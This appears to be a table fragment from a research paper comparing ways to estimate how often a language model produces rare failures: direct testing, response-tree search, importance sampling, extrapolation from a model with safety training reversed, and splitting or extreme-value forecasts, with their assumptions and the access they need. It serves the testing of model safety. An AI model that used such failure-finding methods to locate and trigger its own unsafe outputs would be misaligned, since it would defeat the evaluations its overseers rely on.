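| Direct test with exact binomial bound | Upper bound at a stated confidence | Independent draws from the right distribution | Responses |
| Search of the response tree | Certain lower bound for one prompt | Nothing further | Token probabilities, and activations to guide the search |
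| Importance sampling | Estimate for one prompt | The altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough | Model weights |
| Extrapolation from a model with its safety training reversed | Estimate for the trained model | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Token probabilities before and after safety training |
| Weighted ensemble | Estimate for one prompt, right on average | Early signs of failure are informative enough to limit the error | Ability to continue partial responses, and activations for the best groupings |
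| Splitting on activations | Estimate over random inputs | The fitted distribution matches real activations | Activations and final layer |
| Splitting over prompts | Estimate for an artificial prompt distribution | The sampling reaches the important kinds of failure | Prompts and responses |
| Extreme-value forecast | Forecast for the worst prompt | The tail has the assumed shape and the prompt distribution stays the same | Token probabilities or many responses per prompt |
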